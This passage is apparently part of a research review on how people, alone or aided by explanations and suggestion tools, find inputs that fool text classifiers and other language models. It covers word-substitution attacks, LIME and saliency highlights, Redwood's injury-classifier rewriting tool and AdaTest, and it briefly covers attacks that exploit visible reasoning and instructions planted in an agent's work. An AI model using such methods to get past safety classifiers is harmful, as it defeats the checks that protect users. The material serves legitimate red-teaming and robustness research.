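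The experimenters also did not count the queries used to colour the words for people. The interface had to query the model once per word to measure saliency, so the 87-word review required 87 queries before the attacker made any edits. TextFooler and BAE make similar queries to rank words, and those are included in their query counts. If each of the 170 reviews had been only 87 words long and the interface had measured saliency only once per review, the human figure would rise from 50 to about 360 queries per valid failure. Longer reviews would raise it further, as would updating the colours after every round. Whether these queries should count depends on whether people used the colours, and the evidence that they did is weak.

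A fair comparison would also give people and programs the same number of queries. As the experimenters point out, nobody can ask a person for thousands of rounds, and the programs were not limited to eleven queries. With only eleven, TextFooler could not finish ranking the words in a short review. But if it were given the ranking, as people were, it would need far fewer queries than its average suggests. Yoo and colleagues tested something close to this with a search that ranks words using the model's gradients, which takes very few queries. In their strict test on Yelp reviews, this search used 55 queries per successful text, while ranking by deletion used 189, and the success rates were almost the same (33.2% and 33.7%). Changing words in random order took 61 queries and succeeded on 29.9% of texts. People may therefore be several times as efficient as a simple program with the same information,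 far below the ratio of about 13,000 to 1 between SememePSO and people in the published figures.

SememePSO's figure mostly reflects an inefficient search method. Yoo and colleagues found that particle swarm search used 6.3 times as many queries as a well-chosen beam search, which keeps a few of the best candidates at each step, and raised success by only 1.2%. The number of queries TextFooler uses also varies between experiments. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) cites averages of 750 and about 1,130 for attacks on BERT with IMDb reviews.

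Later studies tested programs under tighter query limits, with only the model's label as feedback. In *TextHacker* (2022), genetic and swarm searches did poorly on IMDb reviews with 2,000 queries or fewer. *PivotAttack* (2026) tested budgets of 50 to 500 queries. With 100 queries against one of the target models, its attack succeeded on 50.6% of short film reviews but only 16.8% of Yelp reviews. The programs received less feedback than the crowdworkers, and neither study tested people, so the results show that low budgets are hard for programs but not how much better people would do.

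The number of queries matters most when the target charges for them or blocks users who send too many. A developer who attacks its own small classifier can run hundreds for little money, and would spend more on people's time. At 111 minutes per worker, the final task took about 80 hours and produced about 48 valid failures, or 0.6 an hour. The workers' pay, which also covered the practice tasks, comes to about $11 per valid failure, excluding what it cost to have readers check them.

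### Which words people chose

To find out how people managed with so few queries, Mozes and colleagues compared people's replacements with those of the four programs. They included both successful and unsuccessful attacks, but only reviews that had kept their sentiment.

| Attacker | How many times as common the original word was as its replacement | Distance in meaning between the two words | Original words that carried sentiment | Replacements that carried sentiment |
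|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.8 | 0.47 | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| TextFooler | 12 | 0.57 | 19.8% | 14.2% |
| BAE | 7 | 0.69 | 16.5% | 4.3% |
| Genetic | 4.5 | 0.44 | 19.7% | 14.3% |
| SememePSO | 11 | 0.66 | 21.8% | 20.8% |

The clearest difference is in word frequency. Every attacker tended to replace common words with rarer ones, but people did so least. Mozes and colleagues measured frequency in the model's training data on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts their averages to ratios. The effect size (the shift in frequency in standard deviations) was small for people, at 0.2, compared with 0.5 for BAE and Genetic and 0.8 for TextFooler and SememePSO. A model has seen few examples of a rare word, so rare substitutes may be an easy way to confuse it. People fooled the model with more ordinary words, so a defence that looks for unusual words would probably catch fewer of their edits.

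People also stayed closer to the original meaning than every program except Genetic. The measure is the cosine distance between word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words, like Word2Vec's), where smaller means more similar. The gap between people and TextFooler is about half a standard deviation, and the gaps to BAE and SememePSO are about one. The embeddings come from a set designed to place opposites far apart, but one of SememePSO's closest pairs was still "positive" and "negative".

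People made such reversals too. Mozes and colleagues list the replacements that changed sentiment most, and those made by people include "worst" to "best", "bad" to "great" and "love" to "hate". All came from reviews that readers still judged to have their original sentiment. A review can keep its overall sentiment despite one reversed word if enough of the remaining text supports that sentiment, and apparently some workers understood the rule about meaning to apply to the review as a whole. Others may have ignored the rule.

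The model judged sentiment, but more than three quarters of the words people replaced carried none. People replaced sentiment words such as "great" and "awful" slightly more often than the programs did, though the difference was statistically reliable only against BAE. The difference was larger for the words they put in. Sentiment words made up 20.7% of people's replacements, compared with about 14% for TextFooler and Genetic and 4.3% for BAE.

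People tended to edit words near the beginning and end of a review, as did the algorithms TextFooler and SememePSO. Mozes and colleagues suggest that readers pay more attention to these parts. Focusing on them doesn't seem to have helped, because edits at the start, middle and end lowered the model's confidence by similar amounts.

The coloured words had surprisingly little visible effect on the order of edits. The correlation between a word's saliency and when it was replaced was only −0.05. But reviews in which people had replaced more salient words were more likely to fool the model (a correlation of 0.26, which accounts for only about 7% of the variation in success), and rounds with more salient replacements changed its confidence more (0.12). Mozes and colleagues could not tell whether workers looked at the colours. They also showed the colours to every worker, so a comparison with people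 who had no highlighting has to come from other experiments.

People's edits also became less effective as they went on. The average change in the model's confidence was largest in the first few rounds and fell sharply after about the sixth. Workers may have used their best ideas first, or a few words may have accounted for most of the model's confidence, so that changing the others had little effect. The average also combines easy and hard reviews. Some successes still came late. The mean number of queries was 10.9, with a standard deviation of 13.8, which suggests that many searches succeeded quickly and a few were very long.

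These patterns describe what people did but don't prove that any of it made them efficient. The 1,303 replacements came from only 43 people working on 170 reviews, so a few workers with strong habits could influence the averages. Mozes and colleagues had no information about the workers' language skills or earlier experience with similar tasks. All the texts were informal film reviews in English, and the workers tried to fool only one classifier.

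### What later experiments add

No one appears to have repeated the word-replacement task with people since, either on other texts or against a current language model. The closest later study is a 2026 experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, which used a similar interface but let attackers rewrite whole statements. The target was ModernBERT, a newer model of the same general type as RoBERTa, trained to tell true personal stories from invented ones. It was right 78% of the time, less often than the film-review classifier. Attackers had to make a true story look invented or an invented one look true without changing its meaning.

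Unlike the 2021 study, this experiment gave people and Llama 3.3, an open language model, the same budget of at most ten attempts per statement. Both received the same instructions and saw the same labels and confidence scores. People were no longer more efficient. They needed 4.45 attempts on average to reach their largest change in the classifier's confidence, 46% more than Llama's 3.04. This measure differs from the one used in 2021, because an attack can reach its largest change without fooling the classifier.

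People made invented stories look true 52.7% of the time and true stories look invented 52.2% of the time. Llama succeeded 90.6% of the time at the first task and 4.2% at the second. Pfründer and colleagues found that Llama made similar changes for both tasks, while people changed the relevant features in opposite directions. People had some idea of what makes a story sound invented, but Llama mostly wrote in a style that the classifier labeled as true. Even when asked only to paraphrase, with no mention of lying, Llama made 35.4% of invented stories look true on its first attempt.

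People again had trouble keeping their rewrites valid. Independent readers judged whether each rewritten story followed from a summary of the original, and the human versions did worse than the originals, while Llama's did not. Pfründer and colleagues therefore removed the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, almost a quarter of the total, before calculating the success rates above. If those 70 were counted as failures, people's success rate across both directions would fall to about 40%. Llama's combined rate is about 54%, or about 45% if the 52 sequences that the experimenters dropped because Llama had shortened a text too much are also counted as failures. So people and Llama had similar success rates overall, though they succeeded at different things.

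Work on automated word replacement has continued, much of it against small classifiers. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) still uses BAE for comparison and BERT as a target. The targets in *PivotAttack* include a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5, a more recent language model. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) moves further from the 2021 setting by using language models to write natural-sounding adversarial text against other language models. The resulting examples also fooled models not used in the attack.

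## Explanations as hints

Researchers have compared people who saw an explanation of a model's decision, such as the coloured words in the film reviews, with people who did not. Their results differ, partly because "explanation" can refer to several different calculations.

### Where the highlights come from

The simplest calculation is word saliency. If *f*(*x*) is the model's confidence in its prediction for a text *x*, then

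saliency of word *i* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without word *i*)

Measuring each word's importance by removing it alone works badly when either of two words is enough to support the prediction. Suppose a hotel review calls a room both "filthy" and "disgusting", and a model is 95% confident that the review is negative. Removing either word might only lower the confidence to 94%, because the other word is still there, so neither would look important. Removing both might lower it to 40%.

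Wallace and colleagues used gradients for their neural quiz model to avoid a separate query for every word. They multiplied each word's embedding by the prediction's gradient with respect to it, which estimates how the prediction would change if the embedding were zero. A related method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the actual text.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which removes words in random groups and needs no access to the model's parameters. For a text, it works as follows:

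1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of its words removed.
2. Ask the target model for a prediction on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the target model's output from the words that remain, using only a limited number of words.

The last step chooses word weights *w* that minimise

Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *w* · *z*′)²

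Here *z* is one of the copies, and *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words it kept. The function π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance *D* from the original grows, and σ sets how quickly. The interface then highlights the words with the largest weights. Because LIME often removes "filthy" and "disgusting" together, it can detect that both matter.

LIME needs many queries. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies in one of their timing tests. The copies are also random, so two runs on the same text can highlight different words. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) mentions this as a known problem. Many copies also look nothing like ordinary text. In the version that *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes, LIME is equally likely to remove any number of the text's distinct words, so it removes about half of them on average.

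A linear classifier needs no such approximation, because it already gives each word a fixed weight:

score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* measures how prominent a word is in the text, and *b* is a constant. A word's weight is the same in every text, so the weights are a complete, global description of the model. For a more complicated model, researchers can train a linear "student" to imitate its predictions and use the student's weights instead.

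LIME's weights, by contrast, describe how the model behaves on one text and close variants of it. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a word can matter for that text but not for the model in general, or vice versa.

### Highlights on the screen

Fu, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Challenge AI's Mind*, had 112 crowdworkers write sentences to fool a model that labelled text as positive, negative or neutral. LIME highlighted words in green, red or yellow according to the label they supported. In an example from the designers, a writer praises crowdsourcing as an "excellent" approach, sees that the word is highlighted in green, and changes it to "effective". The sentence is still positive, but the model now labels it neutral.

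The two groups differed in their starting text as well as the colours. The baseline group saw no colours and started with an empty text box. The other group saw the colours and started with a sentence that the model had already misclassified, which they could edit. After other people checked the claimed errors, the two groups' success rates were 38.2% and 37.7%. Workers who had the colours and the starting sentence took 56.4 seconds per sentence, 13.8% less than the baseline group's 65.4 seconds. At a success rate of about 38%, this is roughly 24 confirmed errors an hour instead of 21.

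Fu and colleagues think the time saving may come from editing a sentence instead of writing one, in which case the colours may have contributed nothing. They still conclude that explanations help people fool the model, but their experiment can't show this without at least one more group, which would either see the colours and start with an empty box or start with a sentence and see no colours.

The equal success rates are a little surprising, since a worker who started from a misclassified sentence could have kept most of it. Fu and colleagues suggest that workers were unfamiliar with the colours. Experts found them confusing too. One AI developer wondered why "I can run longer now", which the model had labelled negative, had no words in the colour for negative. The experiment also had only 555 sentences, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

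In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 173 crowdworkers to seven groups of about 25 that differed only in the explanation. The workers read hotel reviews, guessed whether a model had classified each one as genuine or fake, and then had three minutes to lower the model's confidence by editing the review. The prediction and confidence updated as they edited. They could paraphrase or change irrelevant details but had to preserve the experience the guest described.

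The targets were a linear classifier with 87.8% accuracy and a BERT-based classifier with 89.8% accuracy. People can tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones only about 60% of the time, so workers probably had few correct ideas about the models' cues beforehand. Each worker edited 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. Workers saw explanations only with the training reviews, and those in a control group saw none. A test review followed every two training reviews, so that workers had less time to forget what they had learned.

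For BERT, the explanations were highlights based on LIME, integrated gradients, or the weights of a linear student model trained on BERT's predictions for about 13,700 other reviews. Another group saw the student model's highlights and a list of 40 words, the 20 that most strongly indicated each label.

| Target model and explanation | Training reviews flipped | Test reviews flipped | Fall in confidence, training (points) | Fall in confidence, test (points) |
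|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 8.2% | 15.0% | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear, its own weights | 36.7% | 16.0% | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 15.0% | 12.4% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT, student's weights | 32.2% | 21.3% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| BERT, student's weights and word list | 40.6% | 31.6% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

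An organiser who wants to find failures can leave the explanation on the screen, so the training figures are the better guide to what an interface should show. LIME did not help even in training. Integrated gradients raised the share of flipped reviews by about 9 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 17), and the student's weights raised it by about 17 (9 to 25). The group with the word list did best.

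In the hotel experiment, 67.2% of the first words that workers replaced were among the fifth of words that LIME highlighted most strongly, a higher share than with any other explanation. But editing the words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than editing those highlighted by integrated gradients or the student. In the film-review experiment, the colours had almost no relation to the order in which workers edited words.

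In the 90-minute session, a worker in the BERT control group flipped about 4 of 30 reviews, or 2.8 an hour, counting both training and test reviews. A worker with the word list flipped about 11, or 7.5 an hour. Not all of these flips are valid failures. The experimenters inspected the edits and rejected submissions that broke the rules, but they did not have independent readers judge the results. BERT was also wrong about roughly one review in ten before any edits, so some flips will have corrected the model instead of fooling it.

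### What people could still do without the explanation

The test reviews measured what workers had learned. Those who had trained with LIME flipped fewer test reviews than the control group, but the difference could be due to chance (95% interval from 13 points fewer to 4 more). The gain from integrated gradients mostly disappeared. Workers who had seen the student's weights alone flipped about 7 points more than the control group (−1 to 15). Only the group that had also seen the word list clearly did better than the control group, by about 19 points (11 to 27).

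People may retain little from seeing the linear classifier's weights. Workers who could see them flipped more than four times as many training reviews as the control group, but the two groups were almost equal on test reviews. Arora and colleagues report that confidence fell about 3 points more on test reviews for the workers shown the weights, and they call this difference significant. But their 95% interval, −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero, so the evidence for even this small gain is weak.

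Across the seven groups, workers correctly guessed the model's verdict between 53% and 61% of the time, and no explanation significantly improved their accuracy. A person has to weigh all the words in a review to predict the verdict, but may need to know only a few influential words to change it. Someone can therefore fool a model without understanding it well, and a test of whether an explanation improves understanding may not show how much the explanation helps an attacker.

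An explanation can even make people worse at predicting a model's output, though the evidence comes from image classifiers and a guessing task in which nobody tried to fool the model. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed crowdworkers photographs that a neural network had misclassified and asked them to pick the network's wrong label from five options. Some workers also saw five saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered most to the network. In the better-controlled experiment, which used 200 images and separate workers in each group, workers' accuracy was 0.73 without the maps and 0.63 with them. In an earlier experiment, where most workers took part in both conditions, accuracy was 0.81 without the maps and 0.73 with them.

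The harm depended on the type of mistake. When the network had confused two things that look alike, the maps lowered accuracy from 0.84 to 0.66. When it had relied on the background, such as labeling a picture "shower curtain" because it showed a bathroom, they lowered accuracy from 0.59 to 0.41. Accuracy rose slightly, though not significantly, when the network had focused on part of an object or on another object. Perhaps the maps drew people's attention to small regions even when the overall appearance was a better clue. Shen and Huang also suggest that the maps may not describe the network accurately enough, especially where it fails.

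### Spotting stock clues

The quiz writers in *Trick Me If You Can* had better reasons to study the explanations, since they wrote quiz questions as a hobby and could win prizes. Besides highlighting words, the interface showed the system's top five guesses and the point at which the system first had the right answer. The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. They wrote 807 against an information-retrieval system, which matches clues to stored text, and 406 against a neural network.

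In some of the edit logs, authors fooled the system by changing the words that the interface highlighted. In a question about conic sections, the interface highlighted "ellipse" and "parabola". The author replaced the phrase containing them with one about area, and the system guessed "sphere". In another question, replacing the highlighted word "molecules" with "species" was enough to fool the system. But one author repeatedly edited the highlighted words in a question aimed at the neural network, failed to fool it, and submitted the question anyway.

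Several question writers said in interviews that the interface was most useful for identifying "stock" clues, which appear in many quiz questions. One had written about the Congress of Vienna and mentioned that Kraków became a free city. The system recognised the clue immediately, and the writer learned that it was more common than they had thought. Learning that a clue is common is more useful than learning which word matters in one sentence, because the writer can avoid that clue in later questions and look for less familiar ones.

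Some of the weaknesses that question writers found in one system also appeared in others. In the first round, the writers saw only the retrieval system's output, but their questions also fooled neural models. One such model answered 54.1% of ordinary questions correctly but only 32.4% of the new ones. Human players answered 89.7% of a sample of the new questions correctly, compared with 84.2% of standard questions, so the new questions were not simply worse. However, questions aimed at the neural network in the second round had little effect on the retrieval system.

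Every writer had the same interface, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the highlights from that of the guesses or the writers' own skill. Later versions have the same limitation. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) describes a writing competition in which all writers saw highlighted words and the passages the system had retrieved. Liu (2024), in *A novel interface for adversarial trivia question-writing*, added lists of similar questions and suggestions for underused topics, but tested the interface only on ten of Liu's own questions. The system briefly answered two of them incorrectly but had the right answer to all ten by the end.

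### One text or a rule for many

The difference between local and global explanations could account for much of this pattern. A local explanation shows which words support the verdict on one text, but an attacker who moves on to another text needs a rule that works there too. A word list and a warning about stock clues both provide such rules. LIME may give the same word a large weight in one review and a small one in the next, which makes a rule hard to learn even if each weight is correct for its own review.

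LIME also estimates the effect of removing words, but attackers often need to know which words to add. A highlight can mark "family" as a word that makes a review look fake, but it can't show a word from outside the review that would make it look genuine. The word list provides such words, and workers used it. On the test reviews, when they could no longer see the list, 18.2% of their insertions and 17.3% of their deletions involved words from it.

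Global explanations do not always help, though. The linear classifier's weights were global and exact, but workers who had seen them as highlights flipped barely more test reviews than the control group. Highlights show the weights of only the words that occur in a review, so workers have to infer the general pattern from many examples. The list gave workers the strongest words all at once. The way the information was presented may therefore have mattered as much as its source.

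Arora and colleagues had no group that saw the list without highlights, so the list and the highlights could also have worked only in combination. The crowdworkers used their own computers and could have written down the 40 words, so some of what looks like learning may have been copying. Ribeiro and colleagues offer a possible middle way with SP-LIME, which selects a small set of examples whose local explanations together represent the model. No one appears to have tested whether it helps attackers.

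A local explanation can still be enough for an attacker who only wants to fool the model on one text, as the training results for integrated gradients suggest. LIME's failure in the same task must have another cause, such as its instability or the unnatural texts it uses to estimate its weights.

### Explanations of chat models

Chat models make these calculations harder because they output whole texts, which can differ each time a user sends the same prompt. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, adapt word removal to this setting. A classifier first scores the model's reply for some property, such as toxicity. Their method then replaces words or sentences in the prompt with underscores and looks for replacements that alter the probability of replies with that property. An attacker can use the result to see which parts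 of a prompt produce the behaviour. Goethals and colleagues suggest that this could improve red teaming. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise predicts that tracing outputs back to parts of the input would speed up human attackers' attempts.

Some chat models also display their reasoning before they answer. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) claims that visible reasoning, as in DeepSeek-R1, shows attackers how the model makes decisions. This is plausible because the reasoning can include a general rule in words, such as which feature of a request led to a refusal, while LIME's highlights did not. Attackers could test the stated reason by changing that feature and trying again.

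No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this by showing the reasoning to some human attackers and hiding it from others. The 2026 agent competition was not such a test, since Dziemian and colleagues turned off reasoning mode for all but three of their 13 models and did not vary what participants saw.

Researchers have run comparisons of this kind with automated attackers. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), removing the part of the system that gives the attacker written rationales about safety lowered the attacker's success rate by 7 to 8 percentage points. *CoER* (2026) tested an attacker that could plant up to three malicious instructions in an agent's work. The attacker succeeded in 38.75% of cases when it had the history of earlier attempts and traces of the agent's behaviour, and in 29.57% when it had neither. The traces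 record what the agent did but not why, so only the study of image generators bears on explanations. The attacker in that study was a model that received rationales as part of its normal input, whereas people may misread an explanation or not read it.

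## Tools that suggest edits or whole attacks

An explanation can show attackers which words matter, but they still have to think of what to write instead. Some tools propose a new word, a question or a complete prompt, which the attacker then accepts, changes or rejects. This shifts some of the attacker's time from writing to judging suggestions.

Whether this saves time depends on how many of the proposals are worth keeping. If an attacker needs *t* seconds to judge a proposal, and a share *q* of the proposals are valid failures, reading proposals takes on average

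*t* ÷ *q*

seconds per valid failure. At 10 seconds each, with one valid failure in 20 proposals, that is 200 seconds, which only helps people who would need longer to write a failure themselves. To raise *q*, most tools run their proposals through the target model first and show the attacker those that come closest to fooling it.

### Suggested words

At Redwood Research, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to build a story generator whose characters were never injured. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury, and the system discarded it if the score was above a threshold. An injury was anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. Attackers had to find injuries that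 the classifier let through.

The first attackers were contractors who wrote stories by hand and saw only the classifier's score. Ziegler and colleagues trained the classifier on these stories and on paraphrases of them by GPT-3, an early large language model. New failures became harder to find, so they built a rewriting tool. It works like this:

1. The tool shows the contractor a story that contains an injury. The contractor has to bring the score below 5% without removing the injury.
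2. Yellow highlights mark the tokens (words or parts of words) most likely to affect the score. The tool finds them from the size of the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each token's embedding.
3. The contractor clicks a token to replace it, or a gap between two tokens to insert one. A second language model proposes tokens that would plausibly fit there.
4. A menu lists the proposals in order of how much each would lower the score.
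5. The contractor picks one or types any other change, and the classifier immediately scores the new version.
6. Once the score is low enough, the contractor can submit the story.

The edit that lowers the score most may remove the injury, so in the main evaluation two other contractors labelled each rewritten story, and a third broke ties. They confirmed an injury in 84% of 1,584 stories.

Ziegler and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to measure how much the tool helped. Contractors attacked two classifiers with and without it. One classifier had been trained only on ordinary stories, and the other also on all the adversarial examples collected so far, including 4,904 stories from the rewriting tool. The table gives the average minutes per adversarial example, with 95% intervals in brackets.

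| Target model | Without the tool | With the tool | Time saved by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 20 (16 to 24) | 13 (12 to 14) | 35% |
| Retrained classifier | 44 (31 to 67) | 26 (24 to 29) | 41% |
| Increase due to retraining | 2.2 times | 2.0 times | |

The tool raised contractors' output from 3.0 to 4.6 examples an hour against the first classifier, and from 1.4 to 2.3 against the retrained one. Retraining roughly doubled the time per example, with or without the tool. Without the tool, the 95% interval for this factor is 1.5 to 3.5.

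An organiser who introduced the tool and the retrained classifier together would have seen the time rise from 20 minutes to 26 and might have concluded that the tool slowed people down.

The two effects seem to multiply. If the tool had saved the same 35% against the retrained classifier, it would have cut the estimated 44 minutes per example to about 29, close to the 26 that contractors needed. This is a little surprising, because the retrained classifier was trained on thousands of examples made with the tool and might have learned to resist them. But the 44-minute estimate is too uncertain to rule out that the tool became somewhat more or less useful.

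Contractors with the tool got the highlights and the menu together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. In the hotel-review experiment, highlights based on integrated gradients helped people somewhat while they were displayed, so the highlights may have helped the contractors too. Contractors also said the task was much more frustrating without the tool.

The examples they found were often borderline, especially against the more robust classifiers. In one, a character reaches the afterlife, sees her mother, and then notices her father there too, which implies that he has died. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial stories but only 0.4% of ordinary ones. Researchers on the team used the same tool and wrote stories with much more direct injuries, partly because they had different ideas about where to look, which faster editing doesn't supply.

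The programs that attacked film reviews can also make suggestions to people. You and Lowd (2022), in *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration*, built an interface with four modes:

- **Automatic:** a program such as TextFooler or BAE edits the text, and the person only rates the result.
- **Manual:** the person edits the text and sees the target model's prediction.
- **Select:** the program picks out up to five important words and offers a menu of substitutes for each. The person chooses from the menus or types another word, and sees the label and confidence for each combination.
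- **Saliency:** colours show which words matter most and change as the person edits. The person can change any words.

In one example, the text calls a film "the ultimate road-trip" and mentions Pabst Blue Ribbon beer. A program changed "Blue" to "disconsolate", which fooled the target model but made no sense. A person saw where the program had made its change and wrote "Pabst cheap beer" instead. The model also classified that version as negative, although the sentence still praises the film.

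You and Lowd tested the modes themselves, producing 532 adversarial examples from short film reviews. The manual mode had the lowest success rate, while the two assisted modes came close to the automatic one. They rated the human-edited texts as more grammatical and plausible than the program's texts. People used fewer queries than the program but put in more effort.

These results show that the interface works, but they are poor evidence of how much it helps. The tool's designers, You and Lowd, expected people and programs together to do best, made all the examples and rated those examples themselves. When they published the pilot, their study with about 54 participants and independent raters was still waiting for ethics approval.

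### Suggested questions

A tool can also propose a complete example. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) tested "generative annotation assistants" on the task from *Beat the AI*, where crowdworkers write questions about a Wikipedia passage and highlight the answers. The target model was much more robust than the ones in that earlier study. It was an ELECTRA model trained on human-written and synthetic adversarial questions, and it ranked first on Dynabench's question-answering leaderboard at the time.

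The assistant was BART, a language model that Bartolo and colleagues trained to write a question when given a passage and an answer. To keep the questions varied, it chose each next word at random from the most probable words, taking just enough of them to cover 75% of the probability. The tool prepared many questions in advance for likely answers, then chose which to show first in one of three ways:

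- **Likelihood:** the questions that BART considered most probable.
- **Uncertainty:** the questions on which the target model had the least confidence in its answer.
- **Adversarial:** the questions on which the target model's answer overlapped least with the intended one, measured by the F1 score.

A worker highlighted an answer and pressed a button to get a suggested question. They could submit it, edit it, ask for another or write their own. In some versions, the tool also suggested the answer, which workers could change too.

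Bartolo and colleagues randomly assigned workers to versions of the task and kept the base pay the same. In the adversarial versions, workers also earned a bonus for each confirmed model error. Three other people checked every question. There were twenty versions, each with 2,000 valid questions, and 1,559 workers contributed to the final data. The assistants in this table had all learned from *Beat the AI*'s adversarial questions:

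| Help for workers trying to fool the model | Median seconds per question | Validated model error rate | Valid failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 1.9% | 0.7 |
| Question, by likelihood | 54.2 | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| Question, by uncertainty | 72.1 | 5.2% | 2.0 |
| Question, adversarial | 63.9 | 6.3% | 2.9 |
| Question and answer, by likelihood | 38.5 | 5.6% | 3.6 |
| Question and answer, by uncertainty | 49.9 | 7.8% | 4.2 |
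| Question and answer, adversarial | 44.2 | 9.5% | 5.4 |

The best version produced about seven times as many valid failures per hour as working without help, mostly because the target model made errors five times as often. Workers using the best version also took 28% less time per question. The fastest version was less productive because it suggested likely questions, which were easy for the target model as well as for the workers.

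The choice of suggestions mattered even when nobody was trying to fool the model. In another version, workers had no live target model and no bonus, and the assistant had learned only from ordinary questions. With adversarial selection, 4.0% of their questions were valid failures, more than twice the rate of people trying to fool the model without help. Adding the live model and the bonus raised this only to 4.7%. The tool still needed a question-answering model's answers to choose the suggestions, although Bartolo and colleagues describe the version without the live model as needing no adversarial model in the loop.

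This makes it hard to say how much the workers contributed. Sending the assistant's questions straight to the checkers would have shown how many were already valid failures, but no version did this. Workers asked for 0.7 to 0.9 suggestions per question on average, so they must have written some questions without asking for any.

The assistants had a mixed effect on later training. Bartolo and colleagues trained a new model on each set of 2,000 questions and tested it on several other sets, scoring the overlap between its answers and the correct ones. Compared with unaided adversarial questions, the best assisted set raised the score from 34.2 to 40.3 on questions that people had written to fool BERT, and from 26.9 to 30.7 on those written to fool RoBERTa. But the unaided questions gave the highest score of all twenty sets, 58.8, on a collection of question-answering datasets from other sources.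 The set from the version with the most failures per hour scored 55.2, so an organiser who wants training data can't choose a tool by yield alone.

### Suggestions that build on earlier answers

Unlike BART, AdaTest, a tool from Microsoft Research, adapts to what each user accepts. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes it as a partnership in which a language model writes tests and a person decides which are valid. Each test consists of an input and an expectation about the output, such as that a sentiment classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative.

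The person begins with a few tests on one topic, and the tool then repeats these steps:

1. It selects about seven tests, favouring those on which the target model fails or nearly fails, and puts the strongest ones last, where they have the most influence on what comes next.
2. GPT-3 continues the list, usually 25 to 150 times.
3. The tool runs the new tests on the target model and sorts them by how badly the model does.
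4. The person looks at the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into topics.
5. The tests that the person keeps become examples for the next list.

One user saved a series of negative sentences on which the classifier's confidence in "positive" rose steadily. It was 0 for "This is not good", 0.28 for a sentence saying that the pizza wasn't any good, and 0.94 for a similar sentence about eggs. The classifier got the first sentence right, but that test gave the software a starting point for suggesting more. A developer can then retrain the model on the failures and run the same loop again to see whether the retraining has caused new mistakes.

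Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList, in which testers write sentence templates for software to fill in. Ten people with a background in machine learning tested a sentiment classifier and a model that completes text, with eight minutes for each task. Not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates, they found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Someone found fewer failures with AdaTest only once, and the difference was a single test. The order of the two tools was random, so practice is unlikely to explain the result.

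The gain was even larger for 24 people without technical training, who looked for inoffensive political statements that a toxicity classifier would label as toxic. They worked for five minutes with an interface that scored their text at every keystroke, then for ten minutes with AdaTest, and found failures about ten times as fast with AdaTest. Because AdaTest always came second, some of the gain must come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for at most a factor of 2.5, which would still leave a fourfold gain.

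The same experiment shows that people using GPT-3 to write political opinions still had to know which ones sounded right. Half the participants were progressive and half conservative, and each wrote statements for both sides. Six more people then judged whether they might post the statements written for their own side. They accepted statements by real members of their side about twice as often as statements by people pretending to be members.

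AdaTest users had little control over what the language model proposed. They could accept or reject tests but could not see what the software treated as similar. To give users more control, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) introduced AdaTest++ in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*. This new version lets users ask for tests in ordinary language. It also adds a "Not sure" label and a tree of topics that shows how many tests passed and failed in each.

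They then watched six researchers with long experience of algorithmic harms use the prototype, and turned the researchers' strategies into reusable requests. One researcher found that the classifier labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and suspected that the cheerful first half caused the error. With a reusable request, a less experienced user can describe a pattern like this and have the language model write many sentences that fit it, so they can test a suspicion without waiting for the tool to suggest something similar.

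Six practitioners at a technology company then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three tested a commercial sentiment classifier and three tested a question-answering system built on GPT-3. They each found about 0.8 failures a minute on average, while earlier users of AdaTest had found 0.6 to 2 a minute on simpler tasks. The tool's language model wrote 80% of the failing tests for the classifier and 64% of those for the question-answering system, and the practitioners wrote the rest.

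Nobody worked without the tool, so these figures don't show whether the new features helped. The practitioners also decided for themselves what counted as a failure, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, they recorded a failure when the system answered "What is the best band?" with "probably Radiohead". These failures are unconfirmed by the standards of the question-writing experiments.

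### Rewriting prompts in another person's voice

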